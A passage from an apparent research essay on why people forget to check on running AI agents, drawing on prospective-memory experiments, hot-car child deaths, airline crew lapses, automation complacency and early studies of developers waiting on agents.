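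| A pause of 8 to 12 seconds after every block, with a countdown | 88% |
| Second experiment: nothing extra | 52% |
| The message "End of interruption" | 90% |

Without help, students failed to return to the interrupted task about half the time, even though the interruptions lasted less than two minutes. These were lapses in the strict sense, because the students could explain afterwards what they should have done and said they had not thought of it.

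The written reminder worked no better than a blank screen, so the students seem to have known what to do but lacked time to form the intention. The changes at the end of the interruption helped more than those at the start. The message may have worked because it made the end of the interruption stand out or because it acted as an indirect reminder, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The groups were small, with 15 to 26 students each, and Dodhia and Dismukes tested the long-pause group later than the others, but the gap between 48% and 88% is large.

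About half of the returns came after the next block had started, and these all came during its first question. A block took about 100 seconds on average, so students who hadn't returned by the end of that question usually had more than a minute left to remember, but none did. The developer may likewise have her best chance of remembering to check on the agent just after her meeting, and she may lose that chance if someone stops her at the door with a question.

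Even 15 seconds on a new task interfered with prospective memory in experiments cited by Finstad and colleagues (2006). An interruption can also come during a check. Grundgeiger and colleagues interrupted 12 participants in a simulated operating theatre when they would normally have been watching a nurse to make sure the nurse verified the type of a unit of blood. Dismukes reports that participants who did not let the interruption divert them seemed less likely to forget the check or make it late, though the group was too small for statistical analysis.

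### When a habit takes over

In *habit capture*, a person does something routine instead of what they intended. The psychologist James Reason collected many examples. Dismukes describes a typical one, in which someone goes into the bathroom to find a comb and brushes her teeth instead. She is not idle or interrupted, and everything she does is normal in a bathroom.

Norman and Shallice's theory of *action schemas* explains how this can happen. A schema is a well-practised sequence of actions that a person can perform with little attention. Something in the surroundings sets it off, and each step then triggers the next. To do something different, the person has to change course deliberately at the point where the intended actions differ from the usual ones. If she is thinking about something else at that point, she continues with the usual sequence.

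Many of a developer's habits could displace a check. She may open her laptop to look at the agent, see her inbox and start answering messages instead. Or she may approve thirty harmless commands in a row, meaning to stop at the first one that deletes a file, and then approve that one too.

Stone and colleagues studied this problem with a simplified version of air traffic control. Participants used a mouse to send dots representing aircraft from point to point along a fixed route. During each seven-minute trial, they also received three instructions, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. Each instruction told them to send a particular aircraft to a different point when it reached a certain place, which would happen one, three or five minutes later. The main analysis counted an error only if the participant selected the right aircraft but sent it along the usual route, and could still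 recall the instruction at the end of the trial.

The 28 participants made this error on 7% to 8% of the instructions with three aircraft on the screen, and on 17% to 22% with seven or eight. The length of the wait made no reliable difference. Stone and colleagues regard these errors as a form of habit capture, which is plausible because people did the usual thing while still knowing about the exception. But participants had only learned the routine that day, and there was no comparison task without a routine, so the experiment does not show how much of the forgetting was due to habit.

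In a second experiment, 20 other people did the same task while repeating a magazine article aloud as they heard it. Their error rates rose to 17–20% with few aircraft and 28–34% with many. This seems to contradict Marsh and Hicks, who found that occupying the store for speech did no harm. Stone and colleagues suggest that talking stopped their participants from silently repeating the instructions. In Marsh and Hicks's experiments, the ongoing task already used verbal memory, so there may have been no rehearsal to disrupt.

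Talking made people worse at remembering the exceptions, but overall they handled the routine work of directing ordinary aircraft about as well as before. A developer who can approve an agent's steps well while chatting to a colleague may therefore overestimate her ability to catch the one step she meant to refuse.

Hurrying seems to make habit capture worse. In a 2004 laboratory experiment by Betsch and colleagues, summarised by Dismukes, people who meant to depart from a routine slipped back into it substantially more often under time pressure. A developer with five minutes between meetings is more likely to follow her usual routine and miss the check she had planned.

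Turning checking into a habit would help as long as the surroundings stayed the same. But people also leave steps out of habitual sequences, often when an interruption or a change of order removes the event that normally triggers the step. If the developer always looks at her agents after pouring her first coffee, she may miss the check on a day when the coffee machine is broken. The evidence comes mainly from observing airline crews and reading accident and incident reports, and Dismukes says that controlled experiments are still needed.

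### Believing that the check is done

Habit also makes it hard to keep track of repeated checks. When a person has done something many times with little attention, she hardly remembers the latest occasion as separate from the earlier ones. She may also think about doing it and later mistake the thought for the act. By noon the developer may clearly remember looking at the agent, but not whether that was at eleven or at half past.

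An interruption makes it easier for someone to believe they finished a check they only started. If the phone rings just as they open the agent's log, they may later remember opening it and assume they read it. The log will look the same either way. Similar confusion may help explain why some parents who leave a child in a car believe they have already dropped the child off at day care.

Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1998), in *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging*, produced this error in the laboratory. Younger and older adults worked through 11 tasks and had to press a key exactly once during each. Both groups did well when they had only one task to focus on. When they also had to monitor digits, older adults more often pressed the key twice. They were also more likely than younger adults to leave it unpressed and report pressing it. For someone with an agent running, pressing twice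 corresponds to an unnecessary check that wastes a few minutes, while the other error leaves a run that nobody has looked at but its owner believes she has checked.

McDaniel, Bugg and colleagues (2009), in *Repetition Errors in Habitual Prospective Memory*, repeated the experiment with 31 younger adults and 57 people aged 66 to 88. They told some participants to press the key again if they were unsure, and others not to. In the later trials, older adults pressed more than once about 16% of the time under either instruction, compared with 4% or less for younger adults. Older adults who had to put one hand on their head whenever they pressed the key repeated the press less often, between 3% and 9% of the time, presumably because the odd gesture made each press easier to remember. But Marsh and colleagues found in 2007 that a more elaborate response left older adults more confused about what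 they had done, so an unusual action may not always help.

Younger adults also misremember whether they have responded to a target. *Loads and loads and loads* describes work by Marsh and colleagues in which younger adults' typical mistake was to claim a response they had never made, while older adults tended to forget that they had already responded. All these experiments probably understate the effect of habit. Dismukes doubts that pressing a key once in each of 11 tasks is enough to form a strong habit, and a developer who checks agents all day could pass that number in a morning.

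## What does the record of children forgotten in hot cars show?

Participants in memory experiments lose very little by forgetting, and nobody could ethically test whether people would remember if a life depended on it. The nearest evidence comes from the deaths of children whose parents or other caregivers parked and got out without knowing that the child was still in the car.

### The US record

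Jan Null, a meteorologist at San José State University, keeps a count that goes back to 1998. By 10 November 2026 Null's *Heatstroke Deaths of Children in Vehicles* (2026) recorded 1,071 deaths, 26 of them in 2026. News reports on 1,041 of the deaths up to the end of 2025 describe these circumstances:

| What happened | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A caregiver forgot the child | 551 | 52.9% |
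| The child got into the vehicle alone | 248 | 23.8% |
| A caregiver knowingly left the child | 228 | 21.9% |
| Unknown | 14 | 1.3% |

So about 20 children a year died after a caregiver forgot them. In an earlier summary, Null (2025) attributed 45% of the forgotten cases through 2024 to a missed childcare drop-off. These drivers had meant to make a stop on the way to somewhere else, a typical prospective memory task.

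Null finds most cases by searching online news, and adds some from court records, coroners and newspaper archives. He considers his total conservative, but official totals are lower. A 2015 report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used death certificates to estimate 19 deaths a year over a three-year period. Null had documented 112 deaths in that period, or about 37 a year. *Pediatric vehicular heatstroke* (Chandler, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023) used the records of the official teams that review child deaths, and found 296 deaths between 2005 and 2019, about half as many as the news-based counts. Many states joined the review system late, and not every state reviews every death. The circumstances were similar to those in the news-based counts, with caregivers unknowingly leaving the child in 48.3% of cases.

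News reports can get details wrong. Null's list gives the age of a boy who died in Little Rock in July 2026 as 8 months, while Kids and Car Safety's *2026 Child Hot Car Deaths* (2026), a campaign group's list, gives 21 months. A more serious problem is that the caregiver is often the only person who knows whether she forgot, and she may have a reason to say she did. In *Pediatric Heatstroke Fatalities* (2020), a study of children left in vehicles, prosecutors brought criminal charges in 58.2% of cases. In 24% of the cases in which someone had left a child, the reviews that Chandler and colleagues studied did not establish whether the caregiver had done so knowingly, even with access to police and medical records. The figure of 551 is therefore an estimate, though several sources put the share at about half.

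### The death of Bryce Balfour

Since 2004, David Diamond, a neuroscientist at the University of South Florida, has studied the deaths of children forgotten in hot cars. His paper *When a child dies of heatstroke* (2019) opens with a case from Virginia. Lyn and Jarrett Balfour shared the job of taking their nine-month-old son, Bryce, to daycare on the way to work. On 30 March 2007 it was Lyn's turn, and several things were different from usual.

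| What was different | Type of difference |
|---|---|
| Jarrett's car was unavailable, so Lyn drove him to work as well | Change of routine |
| Bryce sat behind the driver for the first time, because Jarrett had put a new car seat in his usual place behind the passenger | Change of routine and missing cue |
| Bryce's changing bag, which Lyn normally kept on the front passenger seat, was on the floor in the back | Missing cue |
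| Bryce was asleep and made no sound | Missing cue |
| After dropping Jarrett off, Lyn took two urgent calls, one about a relative and one about work | Distraction and stress |
| Lyn had looked after a neighbour's baby until 1 a.m., and Bryce had woken her at 3 a.m. | Lack of sleep |

After dealing with the calls, Lyn drove on to work, parked and went in. She often looked at a photograph of Bryce on her desk that day, and felt sure that she had taken him to daycare. He died of heatstroke in the car. Prosecutors charged her with second-degree murder and felony child neglect, charges later reduced to involuntary manslaughter. She was acquitted at trial in January 2008.

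### Diamond's explanation

Diamond lists six factors that make people more likely to forget something they intend to do. Lack of sleep and chronic stress weaken prospective memory in general. The other four act while the person is waiting to carry out the intention, and his discussion of them includes acute stress, distraction by other events, habitual activity and the absence of a reminder. Lyn Balfour's morning combined most of these factors, but Diamond thinks one can be enough, such as a habitual drive that includes the daycare only on some days.

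He explains the lapse as a case of habit capture and proposes that it results from competition between two systems in the brain. In the first system, the frontal and parietal cortex form the plan to stop at the daycare, and the hippocampus stores the fact that the child is in the car today. The second system, the basal ganglia, controls well-practised actions such as driving to work. On a familiar route the basal ganglia can take over, leaving the driver free to think about other things, while activity in the hippocampus falls. The driver then goes straight to work unless a cue, such as a noise from the back seat, reactivates the first system.

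People find it harder to understand how a parent can fail to notice for a whole day. Diamond argues that the driver assumes she has dropped the child off, and this assumption becomes a false memory. He compares this with experiments by Roediger and McDermott, in which people studied lists of related words such as "nurse", "hospital" and "surgery". Many later confidently recalled seeing "doctor", which had not been on the list. The key-press experiments of Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues seem a closer parallel, because people in them reported doing a routine action that they had not done.

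Once a parent has this false memory, most reminders of the child stop working. In a 2018 statement on a University of South Florida website, Diamond pointed out that a photograph or a conversation about the child is consistent with believing that the child is at daycare. Only something that contradicts the belief will help, such as a call from the daycare to ask where the child is.

People may notice that an expected message is missing and still not check. *Inquest into the death of OVA* (Hosking, 2026) describes the death of a 14-month-old girl in Sydney in February 2025. Her father drove home instead of to her childcare centre and worked at home all day. Her mother looked at the centre's app and thought it odd that there were no updates, but assumed that the staff were busy. The parents normally told the centre if their daughter would be away, but the centre did not tell them that she had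 not arrived.

Diamond also offers a reason why most such lapses do no harm. He borrows James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes and harm follows only when the holes line up. After a driver loses awareness of a child, four things can still prevent a death:

1. A passenger remembers the child.
2. The driver hears or sees something that brings the child to mind, or the daycare calls.
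3. A passer-by notices the child in the parked car.
4. The weather is cool, the car is in the shade, or the driver comes back soon.

Each of these safeguards can fail. Diamond worked on three cases in which both the driver and the only passenger forgot the child. The third and fourth safeguards don't depend on the driver's memory, so two parents can make the same mistake on the same morning and one of them may never learn how dangerous it was.

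### How good is the evidence?

Diamond's account fits the laboratory research on habits and cues, but as an explanation of these deaths it is still a hypothesis, as Chandler and colleagues call it. Diamond used the same word in his 2018 statement and said he had based his conclusions on interviews with parents, police and media reports, and his work as an expert witness. The statement lists about twenty legal cases, nearly all for the defence, including Lyn Balfour's.

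Diamond's work on these cases gave him unusual access to the parents but limits what he can conclude. The parents were recalling a terrible day, and many were facing charges. Most of the cases had also ended badly. In Contemporary Pediatrics' *“Good parents” denial puts kids at risk for heat stroke* (2014), Diamond said he knew of only one forgotten child who had survived. Showing that tiredness or distraction raises the risk would require comparing these drives with ordinary ones, because plenty of tired, distracted parents with a sleeping baby in the back do stop at the daycare.

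The role of routine is also unclear. NHTSA's *Heatstroke Prevention* (2025) names a change in routine as a common factor. That describes the Balfours' morning, but it fits less well with the case of a three-year-old boy in Hosking's *Inquest into the death of AN* (2026). The boy went to childcare five days a week, and his father usually took him. On 2 February 2023 the father dropped his older son at school, saw the fuel warning light come on and stopped for petrol. The routes from there to the childcare and to home began in the same direction, and he drove home. The drop-off was part of his routine, and a short detour seems to have been enough to make him miss it.

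Diamond's explanation can fit both cases, but perhaps too easily. His 2018 statement says that in every case the route overlapped with others the parent had driven before, or the parent had never driven that route with the child. Almost any drive would match one of these descriptions, so the pattern is weak evidence. His claims about the brain rest on scans of people doing other tasks and on experiments with rodents. They may be right, but the simpler claim, that people follow a habit when nothing reminds them to do otherwise, doesn't depend on them.

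Some of the criticism has come from courts. In 2018 a New Mexico judge let Diamond testify about memory in general at the trial of two daycare workers who had left two children in a hot car. According to the prosecutor, in a news report reposted by Witness Directory, the judge would not let him mention "forgotten baby syndrome" because nobody had tested the idea or published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Diamond's 2019 article was peer-reviewed, with McDaniel as one of the reviewers, but it reports no new test. According to the New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts' *Supreme Court orders new trial for Portales daycare operators* (2024), the state's supreme court later reversed the workers' convictions because of the jury instructions, so the ruling did not settle the scientific question.

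Child death review teams also tend to see more fault than Diamond does. In 83.4% of the deaths that Chandler and colleagues studied, the teams concluded that abuse, neglect, poor supervision or exposure to hazards had caused or contributed to the death, or probably had. But that figure covers all the hot-car deaths, not only those in which a parent forgot the child, and a team could record "poor supervision" for a parent who had forgotten.

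Other memory experts have reached conclusions close to Diamond's. Muireann Irish, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, gave evidence for both of Hosking's inquests. She said that a well-learned routine can override even a strong intention when no outside cue intervenes, and that memory may afterwards fill in the usual events of the day. She objected to treating this as a medical condition, since it can happen to anyone with an ordinary memory, and Hosking deliberately avoided the word "syndrome". At an earlier inquest in Victoria, decided by Hinchey (2017) in *Finding into Death with Inquest*, the memory researcher Matthew Mundy named five contributing factors. One was the lack of external cues, according to the Bendigo Advertiser's *Coroner calls for car seat review after Kyneton baby death*. The experts' agreement is some evidence for this explanation, particularly as an inquest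 has no defendant to acquit. But like Diamond, they were applying much the same general research to single cases.

Studies from other countries are small and also rely on news reports. *An Analysis of Children Left Unattended in Parked Motor Vehicles in Brazil* (Costa and Grundstein, 2016) found 31 incidents between 2006 and 2015. Caregivers had forgotten the child in 18 of the 21 fatal incidents, but in only 4 of the 10 nonfatal ones. About two-thirds of the forgotten children were supposed to have been dropped off at daycare, so the American pattern does not seem unique to the United States.

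*Children left unattended in parked vehicles* (Ferrara, Vena and colleagues, 2013) reports 16 children left in vehicles in Italy over 16 months. Adults had knowingly left 12 of them, often to go shopping, and had forgotten only 3. But the only two children known to have died were among those 3, and in both cases a father had gone to work. A parent who knows that a child is in the car usually comes back soon, whereas one who has forgotten may be away all day. Records of deaths therefore probably overstate how often children left in cars were forgotten, even though they miss most cases of forgetting.

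### Has one parent in four forgotten a child?

Diamond writes that in one survey about 25% of parents of young children had lost awareness of a child in the car during a drive. His source is a press release, Safe Kids Worldwide's *New Study* (2014), about an online survey of 1,000 parents and caregivers who drive children aged six and under. According to the release, 11% admitted "forgetting their child in a car", as did nearly one in four of those with children aged three and under. Contemporary Pediatrics describes the same 11% as parents who had mistakenly left a child in a parked, locked vehicle. That is a much more serious lapse than forgetting about a child for a few minutes while driving, and the release does not give the question's wording.

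The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. If 11% of the whole sample had forgotten a child, and nearly a quarter of parents with a child of three or under had, then parents with a child that young made up at most about half of the sample. One would expect a larger share, because ages zero to three cover four of the seven years in the survey. Even if they did make up half, almost none of the other parents could ever have forgotten a child.

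The survey had a different purpose. Public Opinion Strategies, which ran it, describes it as one of three that tracked awareness of the danger and helped to shape safety campaigns. A later survey by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found that most caregivers say they never leave a child in a vehicle for any length of time. A parent who once forgot a child might well say the same, so this finding does not contradict the 2014 figures. Both surveys also depend on people noticing, remembering and admitting a lapse. The 25% figure is weak evidence for any particular rate, but it suggests that many more parents have forgotten a child than the deaths alone would indicate.

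### A rough rate

The death rate per trip can be estimated from the number of children under three, since the forgotten children who died were 19 months old on average. If the United States has about 11 million children under three and each rides in a car once a day, they take about 4 billion trips a year. With 20 deaths a year, about one trip in 200 million ends with a forgotten child dying. The rate would be one in 100 million if children ride half as often, or one in 400 million if they ride twice as often.

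The rate is higher for childcare drop-offs, which account for about 9 of the 20 deaths. If 3 million children under three go to childcare by car on 200 days a year, drivers make 600 million drop-offs, and about one in 67 million leads to a death.

People must forget far more often than this, because a lapse kills only when the other safeguards fail too. Null's count averages nine hot-car deaths in July and fewer than one in January, and parents probably aren't that much more forgetful in summer. Lapses that end without a death mostly go unrecorded. *Pediatric Vehicular Hyperthermia Injury* reports interviews with staff at emergency services and hospitals, and none of the organisations had a specific place in its records for such cases. Kids and Car Safety knows of at least 7,500 children who have survived with injuries since 1990, including some whom nobody had forgotten.

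The 2014 survey can be used to guess how many lapses occur for every death. Safe Kids Worldwide projected that the 11% who reported forgetting a child represented more than 1.5 million parents. If each of them forgot a child once, and had been driving young children for three or four years on average, there would be about 400,000 lapses a year. That is one lapse in 10,000 trips, and 20,000 lapses for every death. Even if the survey overstated the number of lapses tenfold, there would be 2,000 for every death.

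One in 10,000 is still rare, and far below the rate at which people called late in Kvavilashvili and Fisher's telephone studies. Parents probably do much better because a child is normally a good cue. They have to lift her into the car, and she sits a metre or so behind them and often makes a noise. The deaths show that people can forget even when the stakes are highest, if those cues are missing. They give no reason to think that lapses are frequent, and we can't infer from the rate for children how often people forget an agent.

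### A forgotten child and an unattended agent

For the developer in her meeting, an agent is much like a child asleep in the back of a car. It makes no sound, she can't see it, and nothing in the room reminds her of it. She may also feel certain that she has already looked at the run. If so, talking about the test migration in the meeting won't prompt her to check it, just as the photograph on her desk didn't prompt Lyn Balfour to go back to the car. And if the agent sends no message, the developer may think of a harmless explanation, as the mother in Sydney did when the childcare app showed no updates.

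The two cases differ in other ways. A sleeping child cannot call for help, and most of the cars in this record could not detect her, although some newer ones have rear-seat alerts. An agent can send a message, and its software can be set to stop and wait. Many checks on agents are also planned. The developer can set an alarm for half past ten, whereas a parent who believes her child is at daycare has no reason to plan to check the back seat. Even a late check can often save most of the developer's work.

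Other differences make an agent easier to forget. It doesn't travel with the developer to her meeting, and it may be running on a server in another city. A parent has to remember one drop-off on the way to work, but the developer has to check a four-hour run every half hour and may have several runs going at once. She also has less at stake than a parent, so she may put less effort into setting reminders.

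After the two inquests, Hosking recommended that New South Wales consider requiring childcare services to tell parents when a child is unexpectedly absent. The warning would then come from someone expecting the child and would not depend on the parent's memory. The equivalent for the developer would be a colleague or a program that contacts her if she misses her check at half past ten.

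## How well do trained operators keep checking on automatic processes?

Parents are not trained to remember a sleeping child, whereas airline pilots train for years, follow written procedures and fly with a colleague who is supposed to catch their mistakes. If anyone can reliably check an automatic process while doing something else, pilots should be able to.

### Watching a fuel transfer

Each engine of an airliner normally draws fuel from its own tank. If one tank becomes fuller than the other in flight, the pilots run both engines from the fuller tank until the fuel levels match. This takes several minutes, and the pilots have other work to do in that time, so they have to keep checking the gauges to know when to switch each engine back to its own tank. According to Dismukes, pilots report becoming absorbed in the other work and forgetting to watch the gauges closely enough.

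The pilots know only roughly how long the transfer will take, so they can't just check it at a set time. The developer with an agent running has the same problem, and checking is harder for her. The pilots can read the gauges in the cockpit in a moment, but she has left her laptop at her desk and may need ten minutes to understand what the agent has done.

Pilots do look regularly at their main flight instruments. Dismukes argues that they keep this up because the glances have become a single habit, in which each one triggers the next. A pilot looks at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, then at the airspeed, back to the first, then at the altitude. Checking for a fuel imbalance is different. An imbalance can arise at any stage of a flight, while pilots are doing different work each time, so they never practise combining the check with that work enough for it to become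 automatic. Developers also have to fit their checks around different tasks every day.

Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009), in *The Perils of Multitasking*, describe how often pilots have to juggle tasks in this way. From 2000 they studied flight manuals, training and incident reports, and spent many hours observing from the spare seat in the cockpit. The manuals place every task at a predictable moment, but on real flights the radio frequency was busy, the runway changed or a passenger count arrived late, and pilots had to put tasks off or alternate between several. They usually coped. But if one task became difficult, for instance because the flight computer would not accept an entry, it could take up all their attention, and they forgot to return to the others, often including monitoring. The observations don't give a rate for these lapses, but they leave little doubt that skilled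 crews have them.

### How often should an operator look?

Pilots aren't told exactly how often to look at the fuel gauges, and the right frequency depends on what else is happening. Anaesthetists have more specific guidance. Gravenstein, de Vries and Beneken (1989), in *Sampling intervals for clinical monitoring of variables during anesthesia*, noted that the American Society of Anesthesiologists mentioned five minutes as the interval for blood pressure and heart rate. Most patients were monitored more closely than that, through continuous listening and automated instruments. Gravenstein and colleagues concluded that the intervals were not defined clearly enough, and tested three ways of calculating them on data recorded every 7.5 seconds. Someone who looked every five minutes would have seen one in 40 of those readings.

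Many medical tasks have no instrument that measures continuously, so staff have to remember to check. Dismukes describes a technician who was about to add the last ingredient, sodium chloride, to an intravenous bag when a colleague called for help. When he came back a few minutes later, he left it out. The patient who received the bag developed a severe sodium deficiency, which staff found and corrected only several hours later, and had to stay in hospital longer. This is a single case, and Dismukes found few studies that had systematically measured how much interruptions contribute to medical errors.

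### The second take-off at Madrid

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 taxied out at Madrid with the flaps extended by 11 degrees, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Flaps are wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. The crew then found that a temperature probe was overheating and went back to have it fixed. Lacagnina (2012), summarising the official Spanish investigation, writes that they taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped critical checklist items and did not extend the flaps. The system that should have warned them was not working. The aircraft stalled shortly after takeoff and crashed, killing 154 people and seriously injuring the other 18.

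The pilots had set the flaps correctly earlier that afternoon, which may have made it easier to feel that the job was done. All six crew members died, so they could not be asked whether it did. Loukopoulos and colleagues point to the interruption, which broke up the crew's usual sequence of actions.

Other crews have made the same mistake and survived. Loukopoulos and colleagues found more than 50 reports of attempted take-offs without flaps in ten years of safety reports in a NASA database. In many of these events, a warning horn alerted the crew in time. *Checklists and Monitoring* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists two American accidents, in August 1987 and August 1988, in which the crew had not set the flaps and the warning failed, as at Madrid.

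Pilots may not know whether the warning horn, their last defence, is working. In one case, from a 2005 report in the NASA database, a mix-up over the taxi route and a faulty chime for calling the cabin crew had interrupted the pilots' checklists. The aircraft left the ground sluggishly, and at 100 to 150 feet the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The first officer noticed that the flaps were not extended and extended them. Back at the gate, the crew found that the horn's circuit breaker had tripped.

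A warning horn is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it has lost power. A developer who relies on her phone to tell her when an agent gets into trouble faces the same problem. If she has muted it, or the notification service is down, she will hear nothing and may assume the agent is fine. The 50 reports suggest that a single backup is still worth having, but someone needs to test it, and it doesn't justify giving up the original check.

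Trying hard to remember one postponed task may not stop people from forgetting others. In February 2009 a crew at Birmingham, in England, had to de-ice their aircraft and were short of time. They put off setting the flaps because of slush on the ground, and concentrated on remembering to set them later. They did set the flaps, but they forgot the stabiliser trim, which helps the pilot raise the nose, and had to abandon the take-off at 155 knots.

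### Automation complacency

Psychologists call it *automation complacency* when someone supervising an automatic system checks it less than they should and so misses a fault. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance.

In one experiment, 40 people used a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did two tasks by hand, tracking and fuel management, while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

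When participants had other tasks to do while monitoring, those whose automation performed consistently were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied. When they had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation varied. A developer who starts an agent so that she can go to a meeting also has other work competing for her attention, as participants did when they missed failures.

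Later work broadly supports the finding. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that experts as well as beginners show *automation complacency*, and that simple practice does not overcome it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. It also cites evidence that people who trust a system more monitor it less effectively. Slides from the US National Academies on a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li describe people looking at a process less, and failing to notice when it goes wrong, as automation takes over more of it.

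### When looking rarely makes sense

Some researchers think that calling operators "complacent" often blames them unfairly. To call an operator complacent, one has to know how often she should have checked. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, argued that it can be sensible to check a reliable system only rarely. Each check takes time from other work, and even an operator who divides her time well will miss some faults.

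A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a check takes the developer c minutes, faults occur at a rate of f per minute, and every minute that a fault goes unnoticed adds k minutes of repair work. If she checks every T minutes, the checks cost her c/T per minute. A fault waits T/2 minutes on average until the next check, so faults cost fkT/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / fk)

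If a check takes two minutes, the best intervals are:

| How often a fault occurs | Repair added by each minute of delay | Best interval | Checks per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | About 21 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 3 minutes | 4.7 hours | About 210 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 300 minutes | 28 minutes | About 2,100 |

A developer who checks an agent of the second kind every few hours is acting sensibly, even if she one day finds a fault that is three hours old. But the calculation depends on her knowing how often the agent fails, how much damage a fault does, and how to recognise one, and with a new agent she knows none of this for certain.

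It is harder to say whether the people in the experiments were sampling sensibly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) worked out the best sampling schedule for a flight simulation in which one task was automated. Unlike in the calculation above, the best schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Judged against this model, data from earlier research showed that people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, so Moray's argument does not fully justify their monitoring. But they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

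Trust may be only part of the reason people stop paying attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), a study of people supervising automation, found that the automation's reliability did not affect how much their minds wandered. If that holds more widely, a developer's mind could still wander while she watches an agent she distrusts.

### Rare and serious faults

The third row of the table is the most troublesome. The fault is a hundred times rarer than in the first row but does a hundred times more damage per minute, so the two changes cancel out and the developer should still check every 28 minutes. She will find nothing wrong about 2,100 times for every fault she catches, which at eight checks a day takes more than 260 working days.

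Dismukes gives the example of light aircraft that have no central warning light. Their pilots should check the oil pressure and temperature gauges now and then, because an abnormal reading can precede engine failure. Such a failure could be disastrous in a single-engine aircraft, but it is very rare, and the gauges usually sit well to one side of the instruments the pilot needs for flying. In 2010 Dismukes could find no experimental data or theoretical models of how operators monitor for such events, and no standard for how often they should check. From his own experience, he thought people find it hard to keep checking, perhaps because attention is drawn to things that change, and an oil gauge may show the same reading for 300 hours.

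The closest evidence comes from studies of *vigilance*, in which people watch continuously for a signal. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), discussing this research, notes that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. It adds that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. That is understandable, since a pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years logs only 24,000 hours, and such a system would fail on average once in more than 400 careers of that length.

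Researchers have since filled part of the gap that Dismukes described. McCarley published a computational model of how vigilance declines in 2025. Trafton and Harrison's 2023 model applies the idea of fading goals to prospective memory, and is a step towards the kind of account Dismukes asked for. Researchers have also begun to distinguish between ways of failing at the task. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that people's eyes move differently when they disengage from supervising a system than when their vigilance drops.

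But participants in a vigilance experiment stay in front of the display, and Trafton and Harrison fitted their model to a short laboratory task. We can't infer from either how often someone busy with other work will remember to look for a fault she may never have seen. There is still no good estimate of how often a developer would check on an agent that could delete a customer's data once in a thousand hours.

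### What training and procedure achieve

Training works best where the job is the same every time. It lets pilots scan their instruments almost without thinking. Dismukes believes that skilled operators usually switch well between less predictable tasks, but their performance can get much worse under a high workload. Loukopoulos and colleagues add that pilots overestimate their ability to do several things at once and don't realise how hard it is to monitor consistently. Experience may therefore make people more confident about leaving a process alone without making them much better at returning to it.

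Training also has little effect on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automatic system's advice without checking the information behind it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of its work could easily make the same mistake as the first.

Procedures such as checklists catch many omissions, but people can skip the procedures too. Dismukes and Berman examined 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist meant to catch it. Because the study covered only accidents, it did not measure how many omissions checklists catch.

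Changing procedures may reduce errors more than urging people to concentrate. One airline that took part in the research by Loukopoulos and colleagues spent months reviewing all its normal cockpit procedures, then rewrote them so that pilots had fewer tasks to handle at once and could recover more easily from disruptions. Error rates fell substantially, though the researchers give no figures and there seems to have been no comparison group.

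A laboratory study by Craik and Bialystok suggests that better displays can help too. Participants cooked a simulated breakfast of five foods, starting and stopping each so that all five were ready together, while also setting a table. Older people did worse than younger ones, except when the display gave them strong cues to the current state of every food. With those cues, they didn't have to keep track of all five foods in their heads.

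## What do people do while an agent runs, and when they come back?

People who start an AI agent usually decide for themselves whether to watch it, when to come back and how closely to look, whereas airlines write procedures for their pilots. Several research groups published studies of these choices in 2026. They mostly studied software developers and short runs, so we know more about how people spend a one-minute wait than a four-hour one.

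### Filling a short wait

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. The interviewers asked them to describe their two or three most recent waits instead of their usual habits. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes. Seven mentioned their phones or social media.

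They weren't happy with any of these. Watching sometimes helped. For example, one person saw the agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But people mostly couldn't follow the agent's account of its reasoning, and felt they were wasting time. Those who left were often away longer than they intended. They also found it hard to plan time away, because a job might take five seconds or an hour. One person who watched for the end of a run still missed it, and said this happened "all the time".

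Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside the agent's chat in the same browser tab. While the agent works, the user can ask questions of a second AI system, which can read the agent's work but can't change it. The panel also suggests ideas to explore and lists decisions the agent made without instructions, such as which formula to use for the number of dishes at a shared meal.

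Sixteen people tried the panel. Half made short promotional videos with an agent and half built small web tools. Each person spent about 15 minutes on one task with the panel and 15 minutes on another without it, in varying order. Pu and colleagues asked them to wait as they naturally would, which could include doing other things.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
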